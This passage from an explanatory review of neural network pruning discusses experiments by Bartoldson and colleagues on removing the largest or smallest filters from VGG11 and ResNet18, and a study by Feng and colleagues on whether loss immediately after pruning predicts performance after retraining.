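They removed either the largest or the smallest filters from the last four convolutional layers of VGG11 and ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured a filter's size by the norm of its weights in VGG11 and by the average size of its output in ResNet18. The table gives the ResNet18 results. Small steps removed at most about 1% of a layer at a time, and large steps about 13% (somewhat more when the total removed was 59%).

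| Filters removed | Parameters removed | Average stability | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, small steps | 46% | 99.96% | 87.65% |
| Smallest, large steps | 46% | 99.47% | 87.72% |
| Largest, large steps | 46% | 98.90% | 88.03% |
| Smallest, small steps | 59% | 99.94% | 87.52% |
| Smallest, large steps | 59% | 98.91% | 87.95% |
| Largest, large steps | 59% | 98.14% | 87.48% |

At 46%, removing the largest filters caused more immediate damage but gave a final accuracy 0.31 points higher than removing the smallest in equally large steps. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, since it is about three times its standard error over ten runs. At 59%, removing the largest filters gave lower accuracy, though each figure comes from only three runs.

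Stability had a correlation of −0.43 with final accuracy across all the ResNet18 runs in the main experiment, and −0.73 for VGG11. Bartoldson and colleagues call this the generalization-stability tradeoff, and they found that it no longer held when the damage became too great.

The choice of layers limits what we can conclude from this result about important filters. Bartoldson and colleagues pruned mainly late layers because networks tolerate pruning better there. In ResNet18, they removed 95% of the filters in the last of the four layers. With a fixed ranking, removing the top 95% and removing the bottom 95% would both have removed the middle 90% of that layer's filters. The ranking changed during training, so the actual overlap may have been smaller, but the two procedures were less different in that layer than their names suggest.

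These networks also trained without weight decay or data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which left more room for improvement. With standard training, the less stable pruned networks still tended to be more accurate, but at first pruning gave no gain over the intact network. A gentler schedule that removed 10% of each layer reached 94.41% accuracy, versus 94.35% without pruning.

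Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the gains to noise, similar to dropout. In VGG11, they set the largest filters to zero for 50 batches of images and then let them train again. Final accuracy was about the same as after permanent removal. Since zeroing the filters temporarily was enough to produce the gains, the gains don't show that the largest filters were useless or that others duplicated them.

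### Does low loss before retraining predict a good result?

Many pruning scores, including Taylor scores and Optimal Brain Damage, are designed to approximate oracle pruning, which removes the set of weights or filters whose removal raises the training loss least. Feng and colleagues tested whether networks with a low loss immediately after pruning also perform well after retraining. In most of their tests, they removed half the filters of each layer in many different combinations, retrained each pruned network, and compared its loss before retraining with its performance afterward.

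They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of pruned networks ranked in the same order by both measures, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. They called oracle pruning valid if lower loss before retraining went with better final performance, with a correlation stronger than 0.2 and a p-value below 5%. This is a low standard, because a correlation of 0.2 means, ignoring ties, that the network with the lower loss before retraining ends up better in only 60% of pairs.

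The smallest network Feng and colleagues tested was a version of LeNet5 with ten filters or neurons in each layer, trained on handwritten digits, for which they could try every combination of units to remove. They also tested ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, VGG19 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a model that takes images and text, was too large for many runs, so they counted how often the pruned version with the lower loss before retraining ended up worse afterward. They conclude that oracle pruning stops being valid once tasks reach the difficulty of CIFAR, which they attribute to harder data and more complex networks. They argue that pruning scores should take retraining into account.

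The result is strong evidence against using immediate loss to choose between random sets of filters, but weaker evidence against oracle pruning. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose half the filters in a single layer of 64, and Feng and colleagues sampled on the order of a thousand combinations for a network, so the best set they sampled is probably far from the true optimum. Ranking by immediate loss could work poorly for ordinary random sets and still identify an exceptionally good one.

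Removing half of every layer at once may also make the immediate loss hard to interpret. Saikumar and Varghese showed that when weights are pruned, outdated batch-normalisation statistics can cause much of the damage, and retraining can correct them quickly. If the same happens when units are removed, the loss might reflect the size of the remaining signal more than the information in it. This can't explain the result for ViT-B/16, which uses layer normalisation.

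Importance scores may remain more useful when pruning is gradual. Li, Wang and colleagues retrained briefly after every pruning step, and in their VGG-16, choosing filters by Taylor score still gave better results than choosing them at random.
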